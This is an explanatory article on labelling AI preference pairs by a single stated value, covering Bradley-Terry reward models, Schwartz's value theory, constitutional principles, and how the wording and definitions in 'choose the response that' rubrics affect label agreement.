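# Labelling AI preference data by a stated value: writing "choose the response that" rubrics and checking agreement

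## What it means to label a preference by a stated value

Developers of AI assistants train their language models partly on comparisons. A model writes two answers to the same request, a rater (a person or another language model) marks the better one, and training makes answers like it more likely. Raters usually get a short, general instruction, such as to pick the better or safer response. In value-conditioned labelling, they instead judge by one named value, such as benevolence or security, and disregard everything else. The same two answers can then have a separate label for each value on a list.

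### Preference pairs and what a model learns from them

A preference pair is one prompt with two candidate responses, A and B. For example, a user asks whether to leave a salaried job and join a friend's struggling bakery. Response A urges the user to go and help the friend now. Response B advises staying in the job until the user has savings and a written agreement with the friend.

A generic preference label marks which of the two responses is better overall, and sensible people will disagree about this pair. Some will think first of the friend, others of the rent, and a few will go by tone or length, but they will all record only a choice of A or B. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call the rater's latitude in making this choice "alignment discretion". They point out that developers have sometimes deliberately given raters wide latitude. Anthropic,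 for example, wrote that for one of its datasets it largely let crowdworkers rely on their own intuitions about what counts as helpful or harmful.

Training turns these marks into numbers, usually by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are scores for the two responses. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 for A gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Only the difference affects the probability, so a single score has no meaning on its own. A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns such a score. Developers train it so that the formula's probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. For a pair in which raters preferred A, they minimise −log sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)). They then use reinforcement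 learning to adjust the assistant so that its responses earn high scores, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. It fits the same Bradley-Terry formula but replaces r with a constant times the log of the ratio of two probabilities, the probability that the model in training gives a response to the probability that a frozen reference copy gives it.

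Suppose 100 raters see the bakery pair and 60 choose B. A reward model that fitted this pair perfectly would score B higher by ln(60/40), about 0.41. The gap would be the same if all 60 had worried about the salary, or if half of them had found B better written. The data doesn't record why raters chose B, so their reasons can't be recovered from the score.

### A label for one value

A value-conditioned label marks which response better fits one stated value, whatever its other merits. Buyl and colleagues give the exact form, under the name of a principle-specific preference. For a principle c, the label is 1 if A adheres to c better than B does, −1 if B adheres better, and 0 if neither does. Their principles are instructions to a chatbot ("don't help with illegal activity" is one of their examples), but a value with a definition attached works in the same way. For the bakery pair the labels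 come out like this:

| Value | What decides it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | A sends help to a friend in trouble | 1 (A) |
| Security | B protects the user's income | −1 (B) |
| Hedonism | Neither response turns on pleasure | 0 (abstention) |

The label is relative, so if A had suggested only a sympathetic card and B had suggested dropping the friend altogether, A would still get the 1 for benevolence despite showing very little of it. A rater who thinks the bakery is a terrible idea should still give A the benevolence label, because the label isn't a judgment about what the user should do.

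When the criterion is a single value, a 0, which marks neither response as better, will often be the right label, because many requests have nothing to do with values such as pleasure or tradition. A rater who had to choose would need some other ground, quite possibly general quality. Human preference datasets still rarely allow a 0, since it appears to carry no information, as Buyl and colleagues note. A 0 can also mean that both responses serve the value equally well, and the label doesn't distinguish this from the case where the value is irrelevant.

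Buyl and colleagues argue that judging responses by a specific principle can be far more objective than making a generic judgment. Their extreme case is the principle "maximize output length", which a rater can apply by counting characters. They also hold that it takes less discretion to see which response avoids helping with illegal activity than to decide which is "safer" in the abstract. Their argument seems right for principles nearly as concrete as output length but weaker for vaguer ones, as they concede. Their formal definitions assume an oracle that judges every principle perfectly. In their experiments they used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in place of that oracle, and they admit that even "reject cruelty" can require discretion.

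The bakery pair has the same weakness. Someone could argue that B is the more benevolent response, since a friend who arrives without savings may soon be one more person the bakery can't pay. Whether that is right depends on how benevolence is defined. Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024), a competition for programs that find values in text, describes the caring side of benevolence as actively helping and taking care of someone close, which fits A better. The same guidelines count a secured income as part of personal security, which favours B. Under a looser definition of benevolence, such as being good for people, the benevolence label could change from A to B.

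### The Schwartz values

Any list of values will do for the definition above. The one that psychologists have tested most widely across cultures is probably that of Shalom Schwartz, who published his theory of basic human values in 1992. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, places himself in a tradition that treats values as the criteria by which people evaluate actions, people and events, which is close to the job a value has to do in a rubric. The classic theory has ten of them. A refined version from 2012 cuts most of the ten more finely and arrives at nineteen:

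| Classic value | In the refined list |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thought (having one's own ideas); action (making one's own choices) |
| Stimulation | Stimulation (novelty and excitement) |
| Hedonism | Hedonism (pleasure) |
| Achievement | Achievement (success by social standards) |
| Power | Dominance (control over people); resources (control through wealth) |
| Security | Personal (safety of oneself and those close); societal (stability of the wider society) |
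| Conformity | Rules (obeying them); interpersonal (not upsetting others) |
| Tradition | Tradition (keeping up customs) |
| Benevolence | Caring; dependability (both towards family and friends) |
| Universalism | Concern (justice for all); nature; tolerance |
| Separate only in the refined list | Face (one's public image); humility |

Some of these names don't have their everyday meanings. Benevolence here means concern for people one is close to. If the struggling business belonged to strangers, wanting to help it would fall under universalism, which is concern for people in general. Touché also states that mentioning costs or budgets does not by itself indicate power over resources, so the talk of salary and savings in Response B doesn't justify a power label.

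Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, in this order: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity and tradition (side by side), benevolence, and universalism, which is next to self-direction. Adjacent values are compatible, while those on opposite sides conflict. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of self-direction, which goes well with stimulation but badly with conformity because it is hard to seek out change while keeping to the established way. One axis of the circle sets openness to change against conservation, and the other sets self-enhancement (power, achievement) against self-transcendence (benevolence, universalism). In *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (2012), Schwartz and colleagues tested the nineteen-value version with 6,059 people in 15 samples from 10 countries.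 They could distinguish all nineteen values statistically, and the predicted order largely held.

The circle describes people who prize one value as tending to prize its neighbours too, and to care less for its opposites. It can't determine how a particular pair of responses should be labelled. Benevolence and security aren't opposites, since only conformity and tradition lie between them, and plenty of people care a good deal about both benevolence and security. Their labels still differ in the bakery pair, because this user, with this friend, can't fully have both this month. Over many pairs, the circle does support a rough expectation that labels for neighbouring values will agree more often than labels for opposite ones.

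There is some evidence that language models carry these associations. Rozen and colleagues gave six models a 57-item questionnaire that psychologists use to measure the nineteen values, 300 times for each of several prompts. With plain instructions, the answers did not show the correlations between values found in human data. When they prompted a model to answer as a person who holds one given value, described in a short phrase, the correlations came close to the human pattern. If stating one value also brings in related ones, a rater told to judge by benevolence might start judging by universalism as well. This is conjecture, because the models in the experiment described themselves and did not compare responses. Some were also as old as GPT-4-0314 and Gemini 1.0 Pro.

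### From constitutions to separate labels

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, is an early and influential example of telling an AI rater what to judge by. Bai and colleagues wanted to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. They wrote a short list of principles, which they called a constitution, and used such principles in two stages. In the first, a model criticised and revised its own answers in light of a principle. In the second, a model wrote two responses to a prompt meant to draw out harmful behaviour. A feedback model then received the conversation, one principle, and the two responses as options (A) and (B) of a multiple-choice question. The probabilities it gave to the two options became the label. Bai and colleagues made 182,831 comparisons this way, one for each prompt, and trained a reward model on them together with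 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

They had sixteen principles for this stage and drew one at random for each comparison. Five contain the words "choose the response that", as in "Choose the response that is less harmful", and six contain "choose the assistant response that". The other five are worded differently, for instance as a question about which response is less harmful. Most of the sixteen are variations on harmlessness, and many combine several criteria. One is to choose the response that is "the most helpful, honest, and harmless", which is close to a generic label.

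Bai and colleagues report, as a qualitative finding, that drawing a principle at random for each pair made the reward model notably more robust than using the same principle for every label. But each pair received only one label, under whichever principle was drawn, and all the labels went into one pool. If the bakery pair had gone through this procedure with benevolence and security among the principles, the random draw would have decided which response won, and the reward model would have learned from that single outcome.

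Two years later, in *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked the public for the principles. A sample of 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, proposed 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and voted on one another's. After moderation, 275 remained. Huang and colleagues identified opinion groups in the votes, estimated the probability that a member of each group would agree with a statement, and ranked the statements by the product of these probabilities. With two groups, a statement that 90 percent of one and 50 percent of the other accept scores 0.45, well below the eventual cut-off of 0.723. A small group with strong objections could therefore keep out a statement that the majority liked.

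The remaining statements had the form "The AI should not do X", because participants found that clearer. Huang and colleagues reworded them by hand to fit the template "Choose the response that...", changing as little as possible. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Other statements fitted the template less well. For example, the finished constitution includes "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", which is worded as a criterion but leaves the rater as free as a generic instruction would.

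Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one public and one written by Anthropic. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. They say they had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles. They had also included the principles independently of one another, leaving any trade-offs to the model. In 2025, *C3AI*, a paper on how to write and evaluate constitutions, still described how far such a model follows a specific principle as "yet to be investigated".

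Buyl and colleagues labelled response pairs separately for each principle. They took the 21 statements that Huang and colleagues had used to seed the public vote and had GPT-4o judge each pair under each statement independently, with the option of no preference. Each pair therefore has 21 labels, which show where the principles lead to different judgments.

### What the labels are for

The most obvious use of these labels is to steer a model towards one value. The developer keeps the labels for that value, drops the zeros because the basic Bradley-Terry formula doesn't allow ties, and fits a reward model or runs DPO as before. The result is a score r_c for the single value c. A model trained hard on the benevolence score alone would presumably learn to send people to the bakery whatever their rent, so a developer will normally want to include other labels, as Bai and colleagues did when they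 combined AI labels for harmlessness with human labels for helpfulness.

Serving users whose values differ requires labelling the same pairs for many values. A simple scheme gives each user a weight for each value and adds up the weighted scores. In an invented example, response A leads response B by 2 on the benevolence score and trails by 1.5 on the security score. For a user who weights benevolence 0.7 and security 0.3, A's combined lead is 0.95, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a probability of 0.72 of being preferred. If the weights are swapped, A trails by 0.45 and its probability falls to 0.39. The same labels can therefore rank the responses differently for different users, which a single generic score can't do. However, Bradley-Terry scores spread further apart when labels are more predictable, so a value that raters apply very consistently will tend to outweigh one they apply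 less consistently, even when the user gives both the same weight.

Auditing checks which values a dataset's generic labels reflect, and it requires no training. If both kinds of label are coded as 1, −1 and 0, multiplying them shows whether they agree. A product of 1 means that the generic label agrees with the value, −1 means that it goes against the value, and 0 means that there is nothing to compare. Steering discards the zeros, but auditing keeps them because a value that is irrelevant to most of a dataset can't explain much of it. Buyl and colleagues audited two publicly available safety datasets. In the harmlessness portion of Anthropic's dataset, they looked at cases where all the principles that favoured a response favoured the same one. The human label went to the other response in 28.9 percent of these cases.

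It is hard to say how much of that figure comes from careless human raters and how much from GPT-4o's reading of the principles. When Buyl and colleagues asked GPT-4o for its own generic preferences on the same data, those preferences went against the consensus in fewer than 1 percent of cases. They attribute this to GPT-4o having also supplied the principle labels.

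## Choosing the values and defining them

Separate labels for each value can only record differences in the values on the list. If the list omits honesty, a dishonest response can win on every listed value. Published lists range from a handful of values to several hundred, and few were designed for labelling preference pairs.

### Where a list can come from

Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Value FULCRA*, argue for using Schwartz's ten values. They point out that other researchers mostly aim to make models helpful, honest and harmless, and define this by listing known risks such as insults and privacy leaks, which leaves out risks that nobody has listed yet. The ten values are supposed to be recognisable in every culture, and people give them different importance, so a developer can describe a country or a single user by ten weights. This suits a developer who wants to serve users with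 different priorities, but it works less well for everyday assistant tasks, because two answers to a coding question can differ in many ways that matter to the user, hardly any of which concern tradition or hedonism.

The nineteen-value version draws finer distinctions but nearly doubles the number of labels. Yao and colleagues used 58 more specific items, which the theory groups under the ten values, because concrete descriptions are easier to understand. They collected 5,000 model responses to 2,500 questions, most written to provoke harmful answers. For each item, a response gets 1 if it aligns with the item, −1 if it opposes it, and 0 if there is no obvious connection. GPT-4 labelled every response under five different prompts, and the majority vote determined the label. Three annotators with master's degrees in psychology corrected the cases where the five runs were too inconsistent.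 Yao and colleagues then converted the item labels into labels for the ten values.

In a check on 200 samples, GPT-4's labels under different prompts agreed at about 0.65 for the items and 0.72 for the ten values. Some disagreements about items evidently disappear when item labels are converted to value labels. But a response can serve one item of security and harm another, and someone converting the labels then has to decide how to label it for security.

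A developer's constitution is the obvious source of values for checking or changing how its assistant behaves. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its assistant Claude. The constitution includes values that a psychologist would be unlikely to think of, such as fixing only the code that the user asked about. But it reflects one company's decisions and was not meant to describe what people care about.

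Liu and colleagues also used a list of 266 values from *Values in the Wild*, a 2025 study of conversations between users and Claude. Every value on the list has appeared in real use, which isn't guaranteed for values taken from a theory or a constitution. But a study of one assistant mostly finds the values that assistant already shows. If training had made Claude reluctant to encourage the pursuit of status, the list would include few values related to power, even if some users cared a lot about it.

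Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, doubt that value systems made for humans capture what is particular to language models. They extracted value-laden statements from model outputs, derived a list of values from them and removed near-duplicates. They then scored 33 models on these values, using 21 prompts for each model, and grouped the values whose scores rose and fell together into five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. They report that these factors predict a model's safety better than Schwartz's values do. However, the factors were derived to describe models rather than to label pairs, and some would make poor labelling criteria. For example, a rater asked to choose the response that shows more rationality will mostly pick the better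 answer.

### From 211 tenets to 66 values

Liu and colleagues wanted to train models on one value at a time and see which other values shifted, so they needed values that a model could visibly follow or fail to follow. They started from an existing breakdown of Anthropic's constitution into 211 tenets, each a single behaviour. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, judged every tenet on three yes-or-no criteria:

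| Criterion | What fails it |
|---|---|
| The tenet is one coherent trait, with a describable response that fits it and another that opposes it | Weighing priorities in proportion to their importance; a company's commitment to give its AI a stable identity |
| The trait shows in a single exchange between a user and a model | Traits that need several sessions, tools, special system prompts or a comparison across prompts |
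| An ordinary model will write the opposite without refusing | Declining to help with biological weapons or cyberweapons |

Of the 211 tenets, 106 passed all three. Liu and colleagues then removed four by hand because they were too specific to Claude or Anthropic, and three because examples of the opposite were too hard to generate. That left 99, and merging near-duplicates cut the list by a third, to 66.

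The first two criteria carry over directly to labelling pairs. A rater can't tell whether a response gives each priority the right weight without deciding what the right response was, which makes the label generic again. A rater who sees one prompt and two responses also can't observe a habit that shows only over several sessions. This leaves out most behaviour that depends on tools, which is a serious gap for an assistant that mainly operates software.

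Liu and colleagues needed models to produce opposing responses, but the models refused on topics such as existential threats to humanity. The researchers therefore left out hard safety limits, which a developer may well consider the most important lines in the document. One of the 66 values is called "hard constraint fidelity", but its definition covers discussing philosophical arguments for crossing such limits while still keeping to them. A developer who labels existing pairs has less reason to drop the limits, because public safety datasets already contain responses that cross some lines, such as one in Value FULCRA that quotes prices for a hitman.

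### Rules for a definition

GPT-5.6 Luna then condensed each tenet into a definition, following rules that Liu and colleagues set. One definition begins "giving an honest assessment and pointing out obvious flaws" and includes doing so even when everyone else agrees.

Every definition is a single phrase that starts with an -ing verb and has no subject, so that Liu and colleagues can paste the same text into several templates. These include "The AI should prioritize ..." for labelling and a system prompt that makes the value an assistant's highest priority. Reusing the text also means that the raters and the model in training work from the same definition of the value.

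The definition is a phrase of 10 to 25 words. Liu and colleagues don't justify this range separately, but one of their templates for generating training data repeats the definition five times, which would be unwieldy with a whole paragraph. A two-word definition, such as "being honest", would leave the rater to work out what counts. Liu and colleagues want the definition to cover the behaviour, whatever makes it hard (pressure, a tempting shortcut) and any limit that the tenet itself sets, without listing scenarios.

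The definition has to describe something the assistant does or refrains from doing in its response. "Caring about the user" doesn't work because a rater can't see whether a model cares. The definition could instead be "acknowledging signs of distress", since a rater can check whether any sentence in the response does that.

The behaviour also needs a coherent opposite that is more than "being bad". Avoiding padding qualifies as a value because padding answers with caveats is a recognisable behaviour that some users may even like. The public constitution's principle about "the most good qualities" does not qualify, because its opposite is just a worse response.

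Liu and colleagues forbid balancing language, such as "appropriately" or "while still being compassionate", unless the source itself insists on it. Each definition should contain only what favours its own value, since the other values in the set cover the competing considerations. This may be the most important rule for value-conditioned labels. If honesty is defined as "being honest while still being compassionate", the rater has to trade honesty against compassion before answering, and the label then hides a conflict that separate labels for the two values would have shown.

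Some of the 66 definitions still fall short. One describes openly declining the objectionable parts of a request while helping with the acceptable parts. Suppose response A declines openly and helps with nothing, while response B does the acceptable parts and silently skips the rest. Each satisfies half of the definition, so the rater has no basis for choosing between them. Both requirements may well come from the constitution. If so, the model was right to keep them, because another rule requires each definition to be as faithful to the source as the length allows. For labelling, though, two separate values would work better.

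### Definitions written for people

Psychologists define a value by what a person wants, but a rater has only a text. When that text is an assistant's answer, the value could belong to the assistant or to the user. An answer might be benevolent because it treats the user kindly, or because it advises the user to help a friend. Liu and colleagues define values by the assistant's own conduct, whereas Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, judge the advice it gives.

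One study tested whether the advice models give matches the values the same models endorse when asked. The researchers had one model detect Schwartz's ten values in texts written by another, compared its output with human annotations, and revised the definitions of the values over several rounds. By the end, seven of the ten definitions stated explicitly what did not count as the value.

Stimulation, for instance, means excitement, novelty or challenge for its own sake. Learning or trying something new doesn't count unless the excitement or challenge is itself the goal, so advice to take an evening class to get a promotion isn't labelled as stimulation. Hedonism means pleasure, enjoyment or personal gratification. Comfort, balance and stress reduction don't count unless enjoyment is the main goal, because otherwise much advice about sleep and holidays would be labelled as hedonism.

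When Rakshit and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to write the test scenarios, they described hedonism as a focus on comfort, enjoyment or avoiding pain, but their judge's definition excludes comfort. A scenario written around comfort can therefore lead to advice that doesn't qualify as hedonism under the judge's definition. This is a good reason to use the same definition throughout, as Liu and colleagues do.

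Rakshit and colleagues also gave their judge a general test, under which a value is present only if removing it would change the final recommendation. This rules out values that a text merely mentions. The test and the exclusions apply to a single text, so they need a small adjustment for pairs. The rater has to disregard differences between the responses that the test or the exclusions would rule out. For example, one response isn't more hedonistic than the other merely because it is more relaxing to read.

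Some evidence suggests that defining values in terms of behaviour makes answers more consistent. Rakshit and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini how far advice in each of 50 scenarios should encourage each of the ten values, and varied the prompt. Some versions used textbook definitions and others described what the advice does. Answers matched the most common answer across versions 97.5 percent of the time with the behavioural definitions and 92.2 percent with the textbook ones. Changing the role assigned to the model made little difference. Benevolence and security were among the less stable values. However, consistent answers can still be wrong, and the model wasn't comparing responses. Rakshit and colleagues kept the textbook definitions when asking models about their own values, because they feared that phrases like "I encourage the user" would bias the answers.

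Examples placed next to a definition can undermine it. Rakshit and colleagues define benevolence so that compromise and harmony count only if a close person's well-being is a central reason for the advice. But they gave the judge an example with a benevolence score of 1 that recommends talking openly with a spouse and finding a compromise that preserves the relationship. It doesn't mention the spouse's well-being. A rater who learns from this example will count compromises that the definition excludes.

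Even when a value is clearly defined, people who hold it may not agree with the labels. In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) showed people a sample of texts from two labelled datasets and asked how similar each text was to their own thoughts. They checked whether these ratings rose or fell with people's scores for the labelled value on a standard questionnaire. By this test, only 10 percent of the items from Value FULCRA and 5 percent of those from ValueNet, a dataset labelled by people, matched their labels.

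Han and colleagues conclude that the other labels probably reflect annotators' biases and stereotypes. That seems too harsh for at least some of them. Nearly everyone agrees that hiring a hitman is a bad idea, so agreement with a text that says so can't vary much with people's security scores, even though the text favours security. Their result does matter to a developer who trains on labels for a value in the hope of pleasing people who prize it, because a text can fit the definition of benevolence without appealing especially to benevolent people.

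### Two definitions worked through

Two raters can apply the textbook definition of benevolence, concern for the welfare of people one is close to, and choose different responses. Suppose a user's sister has been sleeping on the sofa for a month, and the user asks what to tell her. Response A is a warm, tactful message asking her to leave by Friday. Response B is a curt suggestion to let her stay until she has found a room. One rater will choose A because it is kind, and another will choose B because it means the sister still has somewhere to live.

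Under Rakshit and colleagues' version, B gets the label, because the definition includes advice that clearly puts the welfare of a specific close person first and excludes general kindness and polite communication. In Liu and colleagues' format, a 20-word definition could read "recommending what most helps a specific person close to the user, rather than merely speaking kindly or keeping the peace", with the exclusions after "rather than". The opposite is also coherent, since plenty of sensible advice puts the user's own convenience first.

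The narrower definition would change some existing labels. In Value FULCRA, a user asks what hitmen cost, and one model replies that hiring a hitman is illegal and suggests getting help if the user or someone they know is in danger. This response has a benevolence label of 1. Under the narrower definition it would more likely get a 0, because it isn't meant to benefit a particular person close to the user, unless the intended victim is close to them. A developer who wants to reward care for the user would need to define that as a separate value.

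The definition of security needs a different fix, because the classic value covers both personal and societal security. For example, a user who lives alone in a town that expects a flood might ask what to do tonight. The assistant could advise them to stay and help fill sandbags at the barrier (response A) or to drive out before the roads close (response B). A protects the town and B protects the user, so both favour security, and a rater will either abstain or pick whichever kind of security comes to mind first.

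The nineteen-value version avoids this problem by separating societal security from personal security. Societal security might be defined as "recommending what keeps the wider community safe and stable, even when it exposes the user to some risk", which favours A. For personal security, Rakshit and colleagues usefully include reducing risk, uncertainty or instability even when there is no explicit danger, so the definition also covers advice about savings and contracts.

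The inclusion alone is too broad. Chatbots attach warnings to almost everything, and a response that recommends a reckless investment but ends by suggesting a financial adviser has in a sense reduced a risk. Rakshit and colleagues dealt with this in their scoring instructions by counting security only if reducing risk is a clear goal of the recommendation. The definition could then be "steering the user towards the option that lowers their risk of harm or loss, rather than merely mentioning risks". Under this definition, B wins, even against a third response that recommends the sandbags and adds a long paragraph about life jackets.

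### Broad or narrow values

Splitting security removed an ambiguity. The most obvious drawback of splitting values further is the number of judgments required. Liu and colleagues labelled 334,610 pairs for each of their 66 values, which took about 22 million judgments. Labelling the same pairs would have required 3.3 million judgments for Schwartz's ten values and 89 million for the 266 values from conversations.

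Narrow values also tend to overlap. The 66 still include honest feedback on creative work, telling uncomfortable truths, resisting the crowd, disagreeing with experts and correcting bad advice, all of which reward candour. If a developer adds up weighted scores for each user, a weight of 0.1 on each of these gives candour as much as 0.5 in total, which the user may never have intended. When Liu and colleagues set out to write scenarios in which two values conflict, they discarded 116 of the 2,145 possible pairs because the texts were too similar for a conflict to be likely. Similar wording is only a rough guide to overlap, though, since it barely predicted which values moved together in training.

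For some pairs, a value gives no reason to prefer either response. Liu and colleagues counted a pair as relevant to a value if the AI rater's probabilities for A and B differed by at least 0.5. By this measure, 82 percent of the pairs were relevant to at least one of the 66 values. The share was 94 percent in WildFeedback, a dataset drawn from real conversations, and 67 percent in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety. The missing hard limits may account for part of that difference.

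A list of values can cover most pairs even if each value is relevant to very few. If each of 66 values were relevant to just 2.6 percent of the pairs, independently of the others, together they would cover 82 percent. Liu and colleagues wanted 4,000 relevant pairs for each value, with no pair used for two values, but found enough for only 49 of the 66. A developer who labels the same pair for several values would lose fewer values, but would probably still have too few pairs for the rarest ones.

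Broad values can also be rare in a dataset. In Value FULCRA, hedonism and stimulation are much rarer than security, conformity and benevolence, and Han and colleagues calculate that the most common of the ten values appears about 18 times as often as the rarest. Yao and colleagues trained small models to predict the labels, and these were right about 94 percent of the time on hedonism but mostly 55 to 70 percent on benevolence. This is probably because "no connection" is nearly always the correct answer for hedonism, rather than because hedonism is easier to recognise. The choice of data matters at least as much as the breadth of the value, since the ratio falls from 18 to below 4 in Han and colleagues' own benchmark, built from ordinary chatbot conversations and requests for personal advice.

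It is therefore worth labelling a few hundred pairs for each candidate value before settling on a list. A value that almost never decides a pair can be dropped, merged with a similar value, or given new pairs written for it. How well writing new pairs works depends on who checks the result. Liu and colleagues generated 5,000 training examples for each of their 66 values and used automatic filtering to keep only responses that fitted. Han and colleagues had GPT-4o write responses aimed at particular values, and only 11.25 percent matched the intended value.

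## Writing the instruction to choose between two responses

After defining the value, a developer still has to decide how to word the question for raters. Two raters who share a definition of benevolence can label a pair differently if one looks for the response that shows benevolence and the other looks for the response that would help the friend more.

### The parts of a rubric

Bai and colleagues' instruction "Choose the response that is less harmful" contains only a criterion (harm) and a direction ("less"). The rater has to work out what counts as harm and has no way to abstain.

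Buyl and colleagues wrote a fuller template, which Liu and colleagues reused for their 66 values. The rater reads the user's prompt, a principle and the two responses, then answers which response adheres to the principle the most. Liu and colleagues turn a definition into a principle by putting "The AI should prioritize" in front of it. The full principle appears before the responses and again in the closing question, which presumably helps when the responses are long.

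Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, used a different template. They altered the internal activations of language models to make them express one of Schwartz's ten values. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the altered model's response expressed the value more strongly than the original model's. The two templates differ in almost every part:

| Part | Adherence template (as Liu and colleagues use it) | Expression template |
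|---|---|---|
| Role | An assistant that simply reports which response adheres better | An expert in judging texts by Schwartz's theory |
| Value name | Absent | Present |
| Definition | Follows "The AI should prioritize" | Follows the name |
| Verb | Adheres to | Expresses |
| Direction | The most | More strongly |
| Answers | A, B or NA | A, B or tie |
| Output | The answer alone | A JSON object (text in a fixed format that a program can read) with one field for the winner |

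The role assigned to the rater probably matters least. Rakshit and colleagues found that changing it made little difference to a model's answers about values. Calling the rater an expert in Schwartz's theory carries a small risk, because the model may apply the theory's textbook definitions even when the rubric uses narrower ones.

The verb matters more. Many of Buyl and colleagues' principles are prohibitions, such as not being threatening or aggressive, and a response can hardly "express" a prohibition, though it can "adhere to" one. The two verbs can also lead to different labels when one response goes against a value. Suppose response A ignores the friend with the bakery and response B advises the user to drop him. Neither expresses benevolence, so a rater using the expression template could reasonably answer "tie". A rater using the adherence template should choose A, because A does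 the friend no harm.

Mixing "less harmful" with "more honest" in one list causes trouble, since choosing A then means that A has less of one thing and more of another. Negative definitions have a similar problem. One of Liu and colleagues' values is avoiding unnecessary padding, so the response with less padding has more of the value. A definition is easier for the rater to apply if it describes something a response can do more of, such as getting quickly to the point.

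### Four questions that look alike

Suppose the user in the bakery example adds that the business loses money every month and that the friend would insist on paying them a wage. Response A urges the user to join at once because the friend needs them. Response B advises keeping the job because the salary is safe, and doesn't mention the friend's needs at all. Which response fits benevolence better depends on which of four questions the rater answers:

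| Question | Likely answer | What the rater has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Which response expresses benevolence? | A, because it recommends helping a friend for the friend's sake | The text and the definition |
| Which response would promote it in the world? | B, because another wage could close the bakery | What would happen next |
| Which response would a benevolent person prefer? | Either: A for its motive, or B for its effect | What such people are like, including their other values |
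| Which response does the rater endorse? | B, if the rater is cautious | Only the rater's own opinion |

A value-conditioned label should record the answer to the first question, because it is the only one of the four that a rater can answer from the text and the definition. The second may matter more to the friend, but raters who try to answer it will disagree about bakery finances. A developer who wants advice that works should collect a separate label for that.

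These questions are easy to confuse. Liu and colleagues describe the probability of answer A as the probability that a judge aligned to the value would prefer response A, which is the third question, but they prompt the model with the first, about adherence. The two questions will have the same answer on most pairs, but in the bakery case a judge devoted to benevolence might well prefer B. The labels should be read as judgments of adherence, because the model answered that question.

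A developer can only answer the third question properly by asking people. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, separate this question from the first. They adapt a model's advice to a user's scores on the nineteen Schwartz values, and count the advice as aligned if the values it expresses match those scores, whether or not the user would like it. To check their AI rater, they had 51 people rate how strongly responses emphasised particular values. They told these people to disregard how much they personally cared about each value and whether they agreed with the advice.

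Such an instruction may not be enough to keep the rater's own opinion out. Poole and Jahanbakhsh also had an AI judge score whether the reasoning in each piece of advice supported its recommendation. They instructed the judge not to reward advice for being kind, cautious or prosocial, and to check whether it would give the same score to an argument for a different stance. Advice that prioritised personal values such as power or achievement still scored 3.68 out of 5, compared with 3.86 for advice that prioritised social values. The gap appeared even when the only intervention was a prompt saying which values to prioritise. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect the judge was penalising the values themselves.

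The gap is small, and the advice about power may have been argued less well. But human raters using the same rubric were more lenient than the judge, especially towards the most heavily steered responses, which they scored 3.88 on average against the judge's 3.41. The judge was scoring logic, so the result applies to preference labelling only by analogy. If it does apply, labels for power and achievement will need closer checking than labels for benevolence, because an AI rater is more likely to penalise responses for expressing those values, even when instructed to choose them.

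### Naming a value is not evidence of it

A response can also mention a value without acting on it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh give the AI rater that scores value expression an explicit rule against rewarding this: "A concept name can never increase the score by itself." A text that only names a value should usually get 1 or 2 on their six-point scale. In their example, the phrase "this supports benevolence" does not raise the score unless the response recommends caring for or helping specific people.

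They had particular reason to worry about this because some of their prompts named the values the model should prioritise and told it not to repeat those names. If the model repeated them anyway, a careless rater might have mistaken the names for evidence that the response reflected the values, which would have made the method look more successful than it was.

Raters should give the benevolence label to the response with the more benevolent advice, even if only the other response uses the word. Suppose response A is "Friendship is all about benevolence, and that starts with looking after yourself, so keep your job," and response B is "Keep your job, but give your friend your Saturdays until the bakery recovers." B should get the label. If raters choose responses like A, a model trained on the labels could improve its score by talking about benevolence, which is easier to learn than giving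 benevolent advice.

Han and colleagues also tell their rater to look past keywords to the motivations, actions and attitudes that reveal the value. "Attitudes" is looser than Poole and Jahanbakhsh's wording, which limits the evidence to the concrete recommendation, actions, trade-offs and reasoning. A warm sentence about how much friends matter shows an attitude, so response A might get some credit for it under Han and colleagues' prompt.

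The rule doesn't suit every value, though. Liu and colleagues' list includes using neutral rather than politically loaded terms, and responding without moralising. For these values, the rater should examine the response's wording.

### Name, definition or both

A rater given only a principle's name has to supply its meaning. Buyl and colleagues list each of their 21 principles in a short and a long version, and some of the short versions would produce different labels from the long ones. The long version of "Be confident in responses" is to never provide information without being very confident that it is valid. If one response gives a firm but doubtful answer and the other admits to not knowing, a rater with the short version would probably choose the firm answer, while a rater with the long version should choose the admission. "Avoid professional advice" has the same problem, because its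 long version only rules out acting as if the advice were official.

Han and colleagues use both a name and a definition, which is safe when the two agree. But if the definition is narrower than the name's everyday meaning, the rater may fall back on the everyday meaning. Someone who reads "benevolence" above a definition about a specific close person may still reward general kindness. Liu and colleagues avoid this by leaving the name out of the labelling prompt, which is the better choice for definitions with exclusions like those in the previous section. The name can still be a column heading in the dataset.

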